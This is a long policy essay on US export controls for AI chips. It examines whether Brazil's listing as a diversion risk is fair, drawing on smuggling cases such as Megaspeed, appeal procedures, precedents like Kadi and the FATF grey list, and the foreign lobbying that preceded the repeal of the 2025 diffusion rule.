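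Washington can easily remove limits it sets for itself. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, two political theorists who share much of Pettit's approach, want stronger protection. *Free states for free citizens!?* describes them as holding that international institutions are necessary to prevent domination among states, but that states must keep control of those institutions. An international body that included both Brazil and the United States could, for instance, decide which countries posed a diversion risk.

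The existing Wassenaar Arrangement shows how difficult this would be. It coordinates controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, and its members decide by consensus. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* reports that adding a new item can take up to three years and that Russia is one of the members that must agree. If no state can dominate an institution, any hostile state may be able to block it. Washington could reasonably refuse to wait three years for Russia's approval, but it could still consult Poland.

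Pettit gives the strongest claim to states that represent their people, which would weaken Vietnam's claim. *The Domination of States* disputes this, arguing that when one state dominates another, it also dominates the people there, at least in their power to decide how to constitute their state. On this view, the Vietnamese can have complaints against both Washington and their own rulers.

### How the middle of a network becomes a weapon

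*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains where this kind of power comes from. Economic networks often grow around a few central points because everyone gains from using the same ones. Banks worldwide send payment instructions through SWIFT, for example, because other banks use it. A state with authority over such a point can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut rivals off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

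BIS can cut off the supply of chips to a Brazilian company by requiring a licence for the shipment. It can also learn where chips are by requiring a report on a shipment to an American-owned company.

Farrell and Newman argue that to have leverage over others, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as control of a central point in an economic network. This helps to explain why the United States has more leverage than its allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips, and Taiwan has the chip factories. Yet CSIS found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The Netherlands can stop a machine from leaving Dutch territory, but it has no comparable way to control what a Taiwanese factory sells after using that machine. China has been building such powers, and its recent laws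 allow controls on foreign trade in Chinese technology.

The inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before the finished chip reaches the customer, according to an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that CSIS cites. These crossings give governments many chances to intervene. They also give America's allies some power over Washington. One US official admitted in 2022 that the American controls would become less effective if other countries didn't join them.

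Farrell and Newman explain power without judging it. A state can use a central position to keep chips from an invading army or to extract a better trade deal. But their account weakens the comparison with an ordinary shop's refusal to sell. A customer refused by one shop can go to another, whereas a state in a central position may control access to other sellers too.

### What Brazil could use instead

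The strength of Brazil's complaint depends partly on what other chips it could buy. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia chips provided more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and much of the rest ran on chips that Google and Amazon had designed for themselves. A Brazilian company that wanted to avoid American designers would mainly have to look to China.

Huawei is the obvious supplier, but it has had few chips to spare. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. At roughly 12,000 TPP each, they would total 7.2 billion TPP. The 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's preliminary agreement with Washington would total 30 billion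 TPP if they were all GB300s, about four times Huawei's planned 910C output.

Exports were even smaller. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a deal. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within days.

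The US government has also discouraged the use of Chinese chips instead. In May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the tiers, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. The warning may be correct under American law, but a government that tells Brazil it needs a licence to get American chips, and might break American law by using Chinese ones, is doing more than choosing its own customers.

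Renting American chips located in other countries is a much better alternative for now, because the remote-access control does not cover Brazilian customers. But a supplier can stop a rented service immediately. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, and restored them only after Nayara went to court. Servers a company owns keep running after new sales stop, until they wear out.

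Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make countries less dependent on foreign suppliers for continued access to AI models. Once a Brazilian hospital has a copy of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, neither Washington nor DeepSeek can take it back. But the hospital still needs chips to run the model, and even DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips. Open models therefore help Brazil most if it already has enough computing power to use them.

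These alternatives are good enough that the listing probably won't deprive Brazilian clinics or schools of AI, though it could seriously hurt Brazilian companies that want to build large data centres. On Miller's view, Brazil still has a claim to a fair test, but the controls have left it with adequate options.

Brazil would have a much stronger claim if its hospitals or power grids could not run without American chips and no replacement could arrive before the existing machines failed. Washington would then be in nearly the same position as Pettit's pharmacist, and merely mentioning diversion would be a poor justification for refusing to sell. Brazil's claim would be even stronger if Washington also punished it for buying from someone else.

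Brazil's complaint would be weaker if it had a large supply of Huawei chips it could use without penalty, or if it had leverage of its own over the United States. Brazil has some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths, the metals used in motors and electronics, but it mines little of them so far. If the United States came to need Brazilian minerals as much as Brazil needed American chips, each could retaliate if the other suddenly cut off supplies.

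The Brazilian seller in the sale from São Paulo to Recife has a separate complaint, which does not depend on how scarce the chips are. Even if Huawei had a warehouse full of chips in Recife, the US government would still be requiring one Brazilian company to get its permission before selling servers to another.

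## Whether security allows reasons, appeal and a route to better status

Suppose the São Paulo company asks an American official why it needs permission to sell servers in Recife. The official may answer that the evidence is secret and that explaining it would help smugglers get chips to China. Even supporters of a duty to give reasons have to take this answer seriously, because an explanation that helped more chips reach the Chinese army would defeat the purpose of the controls.

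### What an explanation could give away

Suppose BIS knows about 2,000 missing chips in Brazil because a clerk at a freight company told an American agent. If BIS describes the shipment, which only six people knew about, the smugglers will have few suspects. A vaguer explanation could also expose an informant. If BIS says that customs records led it to list four countries but won't say what led it to list a fifth, smugglers in the fifth can guess that someone informed on them.

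Telling only the Brazilian government would reduce the danger without removing it. An official there might leak the information or take money from the smugglers, and an honest minister might feel obliged to warn a large local employer.

Published criteria create another problem, because companies and governments can do just enough to meet them. Nvidia legally slowed the links between its chips for Chinese customers to stay within US export limits. A government could pass an export-permit law to satisfy Washington and never enforce it.

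Delay may be the most serious worry, since chips that reach China do not come back. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Malaysian trade records showing that one company imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. At 60,000 TPP each, those chips exceeded the old three-year country cap on computing power by a third. If BIS had to hold a three-month hearing before restricting anything, a determined buyer could import a large number of chips in the meantime.

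These are good reasons to hide some facts and to restrict sales before hearing from anyone, but weaker reasons for saying nothing. BIS can tell Brazil whether it is worried about resale or about Chinese customers renting chips without harming the clerk. It can also keep the licence requirement in force while Brazil argues against it, so that a hearing does not let any extra chips through.

How easily a country can game a criterion depends on what the criterion measures. Suppose Brazil qualifies if its data centres can produce every chip that inspectors pick at random from the import records. If 10 per cent of the chips are missing, a sample of 50 has only about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of including none of them. If only 1 per cent are missing, that chance is about 60 per cent, and inspectors would have to pick 300 chips to reduce it to 5 per cent. Publishing this test would not help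 a smuggler much, because only the inspectors would know which chips they would pick.

### How many chips go missing

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved to China. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide partly because they relied heavily on press reports about smuggling networks. If the chips were all H100s, the low figure would equal a fifth of one country's cap under the 2025 rule, and the central estimate would be nearly three times that cap.

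In July 2025 the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records and found an unexplained gap of $3.2 billion over two years, which also suggests a large trade. The three figures can't be added together because they cover different periods and some of the same chips.

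Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have also charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Although charges are not convictions, they make it hard to repeat the claim by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

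None of these figures is an estimate for Brazil, and they do not show whether a "higher-than-normal risk" means that a large share of a country's chips leak or a large number. If one country imports 500,000 chips and 2 per cent leak, it loses 10,000. If another imports 5,000 and 40 per cent leak, it loses 2,000. The first is the bigger problem for Washington, but a buyer there is much less likely to be a front for smugglers. BIS has not said publicly which measure it uses to rank countries.

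### What investigators have and haven't established about Megaspeed

The company in those Malaysian records is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud business accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Its case shows that such an accusation can go unresolved for a long time even when two governments are looking into it.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service began investigating possible false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records that May, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officials carried out a check on Megaspeed the same month, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted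 Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

Bloomberg later found, according to Stanciuc's summary, that Megaspeed imported the GB300s five months after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given American officials a count of its partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia says its ban on sales is still in place. It said in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, and a month later that it had checked more warehouses.

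The import itself may have been legal. BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement at the time, so a Singaporean company could bring the chips into Malaysia unless it had a Chinese parent company or meant to pass them to someone barred from receiving them. Investigators would have to prove one or the other.

Megaspeed says it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously", has cooperated with the American authorities and has hired a US law firm to count all its chips. In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by Alice Huang, a former director, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They warned her and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that the police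 are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, while the US Justice Department leads a criminal investigation. Press reports also allege that a foreign intelligence service targeted Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026. Neither the Singaporean nor the US government has confirmed this allegation, and China denies the espionage claims.

On 16 November, the day BIS filed its new rule, the Commerce and Justice departments published a joint statement about the case. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, and they gave the dates of the investigation and the request for Nvidia's records. They withheld the evidence and did not say which reports were wrong. Still, the statement shows that the American government can outline a live criminal investigation when it sees a reason to.

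Withholding evidence can also harm enforcement. Singapore's police cited limited information as a reason they could not establish an offence. According to Koh, Singapore asked for information in 2025 about Supermicro, an American server maker, but had received little information or help by November 2026.

Singapore may also need an explanation to learn whether Washington objects to its policy on export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) sets out the government's position that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account and acts against fraud. Washington has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion". If American officials regard Singapore's position as toleration, more raids will not get it off the list.

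### What a refused company gets

American export law already requires BIS to explain itself to some people. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, its regulations require it to send the applicant a notice containing:

- the legal basis for the refusal;
- the specific considerations behind it, as far as national security and foreign policy allow;
- any changes to the application that would make BIS reconsider;
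- the name of an official who can discuss the problem.

The applicant has 20 days to respond to the notice. If BIS has not changed its mind by the 45th day after the notice, the refusal becomes final, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal to Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS. The applicant can ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. The appeal is not independent because Kessler would be reviewing the work of his own staff. But BIS has decided that it can give reasons in individual cases, apart from secrets, without undermining the licensing system.

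The São Paulo company would get this notice if BIS refused the sale to Recife, because it would be the applicant. A Brazilian hospital buying from a server maker in Mexico would see the reasons only if the server maker passed them on.

A company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special licences, gets less explanation but can petition for removal. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a company by majority vote. They need reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to think that it threatens American security or foreign policy. BIS publishes a short reason in the Federal Register. Removal requires a unanimous vote, and a company whose petition fails cannot appeal within BIS.

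Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment for monitoring internet traffic, went through this process quickly. BIS listed it in February 2024 for supplying technology that the Egyptian government had used for censorship and for targeting dissidents. Sandvine changed its leadership and began to leave countries it considered undemocratic, and BIS removed it that October. The accusation was specific enough for Sandvine to know what to change. A company that denies the accusation is worse off, because it has to argue against evidence that the committee doesn't have to disclose.

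A country cannot appeal its listing. BIS lists countries by amending a regulation, as it did with Brazil, and the appeals process does not cover making or amending regulations. Brazil may ask for another amendment at any time, but BIS has no deadline for replying and no duty to explain a refusal. A provision for government assurances in the 2025 rule came closest to a formal route to better status, but BIS has repealed it.

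American law gives even governments that the United States accuses of sponsoring terrorism a way off its list. The president can remove a country by certifying to Congress, 45 days in advance, that its government has not supported terrorism for the previous six months and has promised not to do so in future. Sudan was removed in December 2020, but meeting the published test was not enough. It also had to pay $335 million to American victims of earlier attacks, and its removal became linked to an agreement to normalise relations with Israel. Still, Sudan could point to a test set out in law, and Brazil has no equivalent.

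### Why Brazil would struggle in court

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets courts set aside an American agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks adequate reasons, and it requires agencies to publish most draft rules for comment. Section 1762(a) of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from both. BIS often relies on the exemption, sometimes to loosen controls. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the exemption as the authority to postpone, without prior comment, stricter rules for companies connected to those on the Entity List.

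In July 2020 BIS put Changji Esquel, a textile company in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company denied the allegation and sued. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing while the case continued. Because of the exemption, Esquel had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, not just that BIS had weighed the evidence unreasonably. The court concluded that Esquel was unlikely to show this.

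The exemption does not block constitutional claims, which can help a company with property in the United States. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to give up wind farms it had bought near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later the same appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government did not have to reveal classified evidence, and Ralls still had no right to keep the wind farms.

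Brazil could not expect even this, because in 2002 the appeals court held that a foreign state is not a "person" protected by the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A Brazilian company without property or a presence in the United States would also have a weak claim. An American chip seller would have a better chance of getting into court, but it would probably have to argue that BIS had no power to list Brazil at all. That would be difficult because the statute gives BIS very broad power over exports.

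### How the Philippines got off the grey list

Other systems classify countries on security grounds and also set out how those countries can improve. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, the body that fights money laundering, keeps a list of countries under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list.

A country usually ends up on the list after a poor inspection report. It first has about a year to fix the worst problems. If it fails, the task force's members agree an action plan with its government, list the country, and review its progress up to three times a year. When they think the government has largely finished the plan, inspectors visit to check that the changes are real, and the members then vote on whether to remove the country from the list.

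The Philippines joined the list in June 2021 with a plan of 18 actions to complete, including better supervision of the agents who bring wealthy gamblers to its casinos. It missed its original deadline of January 2023. In October 2024 the members decided that it had substantially completed the plan. Inspectors visited in January 2025, and the Philippines came off the list in February. The process took more than three and a half years, but the government knew throughout what it still had to do.

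Grey-listing can do a lot of damage in that time. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Politics also affects the process. In 2021 India's foreign minister said that his government's efforts had helped keep Pakistan on the list.

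One of the tests for the Philippines was whether it investigated and prosecuted the financing of terrorism. Philippine rights groups accused the government of gaming this test too, by bringing weak cases against activists and aid workers so that it would have prosecutions to report. If BIS judged Brazil by its number of arrests for chip smuggling, Brazilian police might also start arresting the wrong people, so counting chips would be a safer test.

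### Poland's visa rate and Romania's bad luck

The US Visa Waiver Program comes closer to having a published threshold. Citizens of member countries can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa. To join, a country must generally have had a visitor visa refusal rate below 3 per cent in the previous year. It must also issue secure passports, share information about criminals and suspected terrorists, and let Americans visit without a visa. The State Department publishes the refusal rates, and the Department of Homeland Security reviews each member at least every two years.

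Poland wanted to join the US Visa Waiver Program for decades. Its visa refusal rate fell from 3.99 per cent in the 2018 financial year to 2.76 per cent in 2019, below the program's 3 per cent threshold, and the United States admitted it that November. Anyone could look up how far Poland was from that threshold, but there was no way to look up how far it was from Tier 1 access to AI chips.

The visa refusal rate is a flawed measure of risk. American consular officers decide whom to refuse, so the United States partly controls a foreign country's score. A government could also improve its rate by discouraging poor people from applying, without making any individual visitor less of a risk. Meeting the published threshold does not guarantee lasting admission either. The United States announced Romania's admission to the Visa Waiver Program in January 2025, after a refusal rate of 2.61 per cent.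 A new administration paused the decision in March and cancelled it in May, before any Romanian had travelled under it.

### India, Australia and Britain

BIS has moved countries to a better status before, though it had no standing procedure for doing so. In August 2018 it put India in A:5, its group of favoured destinations, which made it easier to send India many sensitive goods without individual licences. BIS cited India's status as a major defence partner and its membership of three of the four international export-control arrangements. India had joined all three since 2016. It could not join the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because China and others would not agree.

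India therefore had a rough idea of what to do, and did most of it. The weakness was that BIS treated the case as a one-off. It did not say that another country that joined three arrangements would get the same status, or that India's status would count under other rules. Six and a half years later, BIS put India in Tier 2.

In 2024 Australia and Britain got something closer to a real procedure for conventional military technology. In April BIS dropped most of its remaining licence requirements for them, explaining that both had strong export controls and belonged to the AUKUS defence partnership with the United States. Licences for the two countries had covered more than $7.5 billion of goods a year.

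The State Department, which controls arms exports, took longer. Congress had given it 120 days to decide whether each country's controls were comparable to American ones. If they were not, it had to reassess them every 120 days. In April the department was not ready to certify either country. Australia had just passed a law tightening its controls, and both governments kept negotiating. The department certified both countries in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

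A repeating deadline is a small burden for Washington, because officials can keep answering no. For Australia, it meant that a refusal in April was not final. But Congress wrote the procedure for two close allies by name, so Japan could not use it. Governments seeking better status can also impose burdens on people who never asked for it. Australian researchers complained that the tighter law would make it a crime to share some of their work with foreign colleagues without a permit.

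### Secret evidence in the Kadi case

In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

In 2008 the EU's highest court held that this breached his rights to defend himself and to have a court review the decision. The court accepted that the EU had not warned him in advance, since a warning would have let him move his money, but objected that nobody had told him the reasons afterwards. The EU then sent him a short summary of the reasons from the UN committee, considered his reply and kept the freeze in place, and he sued again.

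The court's second ruling, in 2013, set out how to handle secret evidence:

1. The authorities must give the person at least a summary of the reasons.
2. If the person disputes them, the authorities must show the court enough to support at least one reason that would justify the measure.
3. If security prevents them from showing some evidence to the person, the judges look at it themselves and decide whether the secrecy is justified.
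4. If it is, the judges consider whether a summary would do, and how much weight to give evidence that the person could not answer.

Kadi won because some of the allegations were too vague to answer and the EU had produced nothing to support the others. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after 11 years, following a review by an independent ombudsperson whose office it had created partly in response to cases like his. Another weakness of the procedure is that European judges can't force a foreign intelligence service to hand over its files. If the service refuses, the EU may have to drop a measure that was justified.

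Kadi lost the use of his own property, which is much worse than being unable to buy servers. Venezuela's case is more like Brazil's. In 2017 the EU banned selling Venezuela equipment that its government could use for repression or surveillance. Venezuela sued, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that a foreign state could challenge such a ban. Two years later a lower EU court rejected the challenge, partly because the right to be heard did not apply to a general measure of that kind. The EU had to defend its reasons in court, but the ban stayed in force.

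### What BIS could tell Brazil, and when

According to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, BIS expresses concern in its rule that equipment is reaching sensitive destinations without permission, but names no Brazilian company and gives no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil. Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*).

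Brazilians have been left to guess why their country needs permission to get AI chips. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely explanation is a large data centre being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. If that is right, Brazil has a fairly good reply, because the 2026 rule's separate control on large Chinese customers already applies in Brazil, except to software that recommends videos. BIS would need to explain why it also had to restrict a university in Rio de Janeiro.

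If Brazil guesses wrong about what concerns BIS, it might spend months offering assurances about Pecém that don't address that concern. A minimal procedure would prevent this by providing a summary of reasons, as in Kadi's case, and fixed review dates, as in Australia's. The licence requirement would stay in force throughout.

| Date | What Washington would do | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
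| With the rule, or now | State the kind of risk, and whether it rests on past shipments or a forecast | The public |
| 19 December 2026 | Describe the shipments, companies or weak controls at issue, leaving out sources and anything that would damage a criminal case | The Brazilian government, in confidence |
| 17 February 2027 | Finish hearing Brazil's answer, along with any company that BIS has identified to it | American officials who did not write the rule |
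| 18 May 2027 | Confirm or end the listing, with reasons and the steps needed for removal | The public, with a confidential annex for Brazil |
| Every 180 days after that | Check progress and decide again | The same |

The public explanation for Brazil's status could be short. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could name its concern as resale, false customs papers, hidden Chinese ownership or remote use without identifying an informant. If even naming the concern would reveal too much, BIS could say so and let an official with access to the secret file confirm that it contained evidence about Brazil specifically. Brazil could not check this itself, but the official might notice if the file was mostly about another country, such as Malaysia.

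Naming companies in public would be a mistake at this stage. A Brazilian firm could lose its customers and its bank over an accusation that investigators later dropped, and a guilty firm could move its chips. A confidential note would protect both the firm and the investigation, as long as BIS trusted the recipients. If BIS distrusted the customs service, it could brief the foreign minister or a judge instead.

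A suitable reviewer would be harder to find. The committee that handles the Entity List has the right security clearances, but it sometimes includes the Treasury, which, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, helped write the 2026 rule. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the administration is also divided over allegations about Nvidia chips reaching China. Senior officials from the State and Energy departments who had no part in the rule might be suitable. They would still work for the president who approved the listing, so Brazil should not expect too much from them.

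The steps for removal should be ones that Brazil can take and inspectors can count. If the problem was resale, Brazil could register large clusters and let inspectors check chips at random, perhaps for a year, with the results going to both governments. If the problem was hidden ownership, Brazil could require data centres to declare who owns their customers. BIS need not promise to remove Brazil automatically, because new evidence might appear in the meantime, but if it declined to do so it would have to explain what had changed.

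The public comment period is not a substitute for stated reasons. ABES, the Brazilian association of software companies, has described the extra costs and the advantage for American competitors, but it can't answer an accusation that BIS has not specified.

Some Brazilian buyers may need an answer before May. Queiroz cites a public supercomputer that the science ministry plans to build for about 1 billion reais and that could need thousands of advanced chips. BIS could tell the ministry now which security measures would make approval likely. In January 2026, it published such conditions in the Federal Register for companies that wanted to sell H200s to China.

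## Whether objections from abroad changed American policy

Brazil might not need a formal procedure if foreign governments can already change American policy by objecting to it. Several governments objected to the diffusion rule in January 2025, and four months later BIS announced its repeal. Polish ministers claimed some of the credit. If they were right, the five countries listed in 2026 may have a better remedy than they appear to.

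### Seven kinds of accountability

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) offers a way to test this. It defines a government as accountable to others only if those others have a recognised right to hold it to a standard, judge whether it met the standard, and penalise it if it didn't.

This excludes a lot of ordinary diplomacy. If Malaysia threatens to buy from Huawei and Washington gives way, Washington has yielded to bargaining power without being held accountable. Grant and Keohane call this a negotiation constraint. It can restrain a powerful state, but it helps only countries that have a threat to make.

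They describe seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The last column applies each of them to the chip controls.

| Mechanism | How it works | Could Poland or Malaysia use it against Washington? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors discipline or remove officials | No, only the president and senior officials can |
| Supervisory | One organisation oversees another, as governments oversee the World Bank | No, Congress oversees BIS |
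| Fiscal | Funders cut the budget | No, Congress funds BIS |
| Legal | Courts enforce formal rules | Barely, since Washington can appeal a WTO ruling and so block it |
| Market | Investors or customers take their money elsewhere | Indirectly, but Nvidia loses the sale |
| Peer | Equals judge one another and stop cooperating | Yes, if they have cooperation to withhold |
| Public reputational | Misconduct becomes widely known and costs prestige | Yes, if enough people agree that it is misconduct |

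Grant and Keohane conclude that outsiders can consistently hold very powerful states to account only through peers and reputation. Even these are weak without agreement on what counts as misconduct. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American invasion of Iraq, and the United States faced few consequences for ignoring them.

American democracy does not make the government accountable to excluded countries. Grant and Keohane point out that the mechanisms that make a government responsive to its citizens can work against foreigners. American voters might well reward a president for keeping the best chips at home.

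### Complaints from Brussels, Warsaw and Jerusalem

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the diffusion rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". The two commissioners had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and hoped to work with the next one.

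The European Parliament debated the rule on 11 February 2025. Its briefing for the debate, *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), reports that members feared the rule would divide the EU's single market and undermine its common approach to AI. They had scheduled the debate without a resolution, so it could not end in a formal condemnation.

Poland complained most persistently. Its embassy asked Washington why Poland was in the second tier, according to the Polish news agency PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, said the United States had not told Poland about the decision in advance. A deputy foreign minister raised the matter with the American ambassador, and the Polish foreign ministry then announced that the United States had committed to consultations.

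Polish technology associations also wrote to the American embassy. The Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025) asked Washington to move Poland into the first category but did not ask it to abolish the categories.

The consultations continued under President Trump. Polish Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reports that the new administration planned to review objections from governments and companies until 15 May. Gawkowski also raised the issue with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, told Reuters that the Biden administration could not give a specific reason for placing Poland in Tier 2. He called the talks with the Trump administration "very constructive".

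Standerski's account is one-sided, and American officials did not immediately respond to it. If it is accurate, Poland had some chance to object but was given no reasons it could respond to, so it could do little more than say that it was a loyal ally.

Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, for an exemption from the chip restrictions in February 2025. Lutnick made no promises, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025), and a senior official said that Washington could not "start making exceptions right now" because national security was at stake. Netanyahu was more hopeful and said of the Americans, "They plan doing it", as Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reported. Israel's defence establishment hurried to buy chips before the restrictions took full effect,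 according to Ynetnews' *Left out of the future*.

By May, Israel knew some of what Washington wanted. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* reports that American officials were asking it to control exports by more of its technology companies and to supervise Chinese investment more closely. Israel was willing to compromise, but the newspaper's sources thought Washington was too busy with China to give it much attention.

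Switzerland's economic affairs office hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington, to seek full access to AI chips. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*, the contract became public because American law required the firm to disclose it. A poorer country such as Haiti would have had more trouble paying for such lobbying.

India complained too. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes India and Israel as natural allies of the Trump administration that resented their exclusion from the favoured group. In February 2025, Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed that their governments would draw up a plan for large American-made AI infrastructure in India. The plan let the two governments discuss access without treating it as a grievance.

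These governments had few ways to retaliate against Washington. Among American allies, Japan and the Netherlands had the most leverage, because American controls on China depend on their restrictions on chip-making equipment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that the two countries might stop cooperating if Washington extended tight limits to close allies. But both were in Tier 1, so they had little reason to risk a dispute with Washington over Poland.

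### Nvidia, Oracle and seven senators

American companies objected just as quickly. The trade publication eeNews Europe reported that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and that the Semiconductor Industry Association also protested. Oracle, a software and cloud company, had attacked the plan before BIS released it. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent and hand it to China. His prediction was greatly exaggerated, since most new AI computing power was going to the United States.

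Anthropic supported the controls and wanted to tighten parts of them, but most of the big chip sellers and cloud companies wanted looser rules. Erling reports that Microsoft was among those urging Trump's team to spare a group of American allies.

Critics in the industry warned that Tier 2 countries would build their AI on Chinese equipment, according to a later summary by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. This was the companies' most effective argument, and seven Republican senators made a similar one in an April 2025 letter asking Lutnick to withdraw the rule.

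This was an indirect form of market accountability. If a Polish buyer turned to Huawei, Nvidia would lose a sale, and it could complain to a senator who votes on the Commerce Department's budget. But the buyer's interests counted only when they matched Nvidia's. The possibility that Poland might shop elsewhere was enough, without anyone having to show that the cap was unfair to Poland.

Foreigners, like Americans, could also submit public comments on the rule. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy filed one supporting BIS's approach. But governments had other channels, and Poland and Switzerland made their best-documented efforts through ministers, an embassy and a lobbying firm. The number of comments would therefore be a poor measure of pressure from abroad.

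BIS announced the repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before the comment period ended. Early comments may have influenced the decision, but BIS made it without waiting for the rest.

### Who got the rule repealed

After the announcement, Polish Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said he had discussed the issue with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and was glad Rubio had "taken our arguments into account". Some Polish politicians credited a recent meeting between Trump and Karol Nawrocki, then a Polish presidential candidate. Polish Radio's Washington correspondent dismissed that theory in *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025), because Reuters had already reported in April that Trump saw chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks. Globes credited an unusual combination of Nvidia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

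Politicians have an obvious reason to claim credit for good news, so the timing and form of the repeal are better evidence.

The change of president made it possible to repeal the rule but did not settle what would replace the tiers. Biden's officials heard the first complaints with only a week left in office and did not change the rule. Trump's officials had no stake in defending it, but they left it in place for almost four months, and one of them refused in February to start making exceptions.

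BIS scrapped the entire tier system, which also freed countries that had never complained. If foreign protest had been decisive, BIS would more naturally have moved the protesting countries into the favoured group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended something like this a few days before the announcement. They wanted Washington to keep the tiers but promote Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole EU. Polish industry had also asked for Poland to be promoted. Scrapping the system was much closer to what Nvidia and Oracle wanted.

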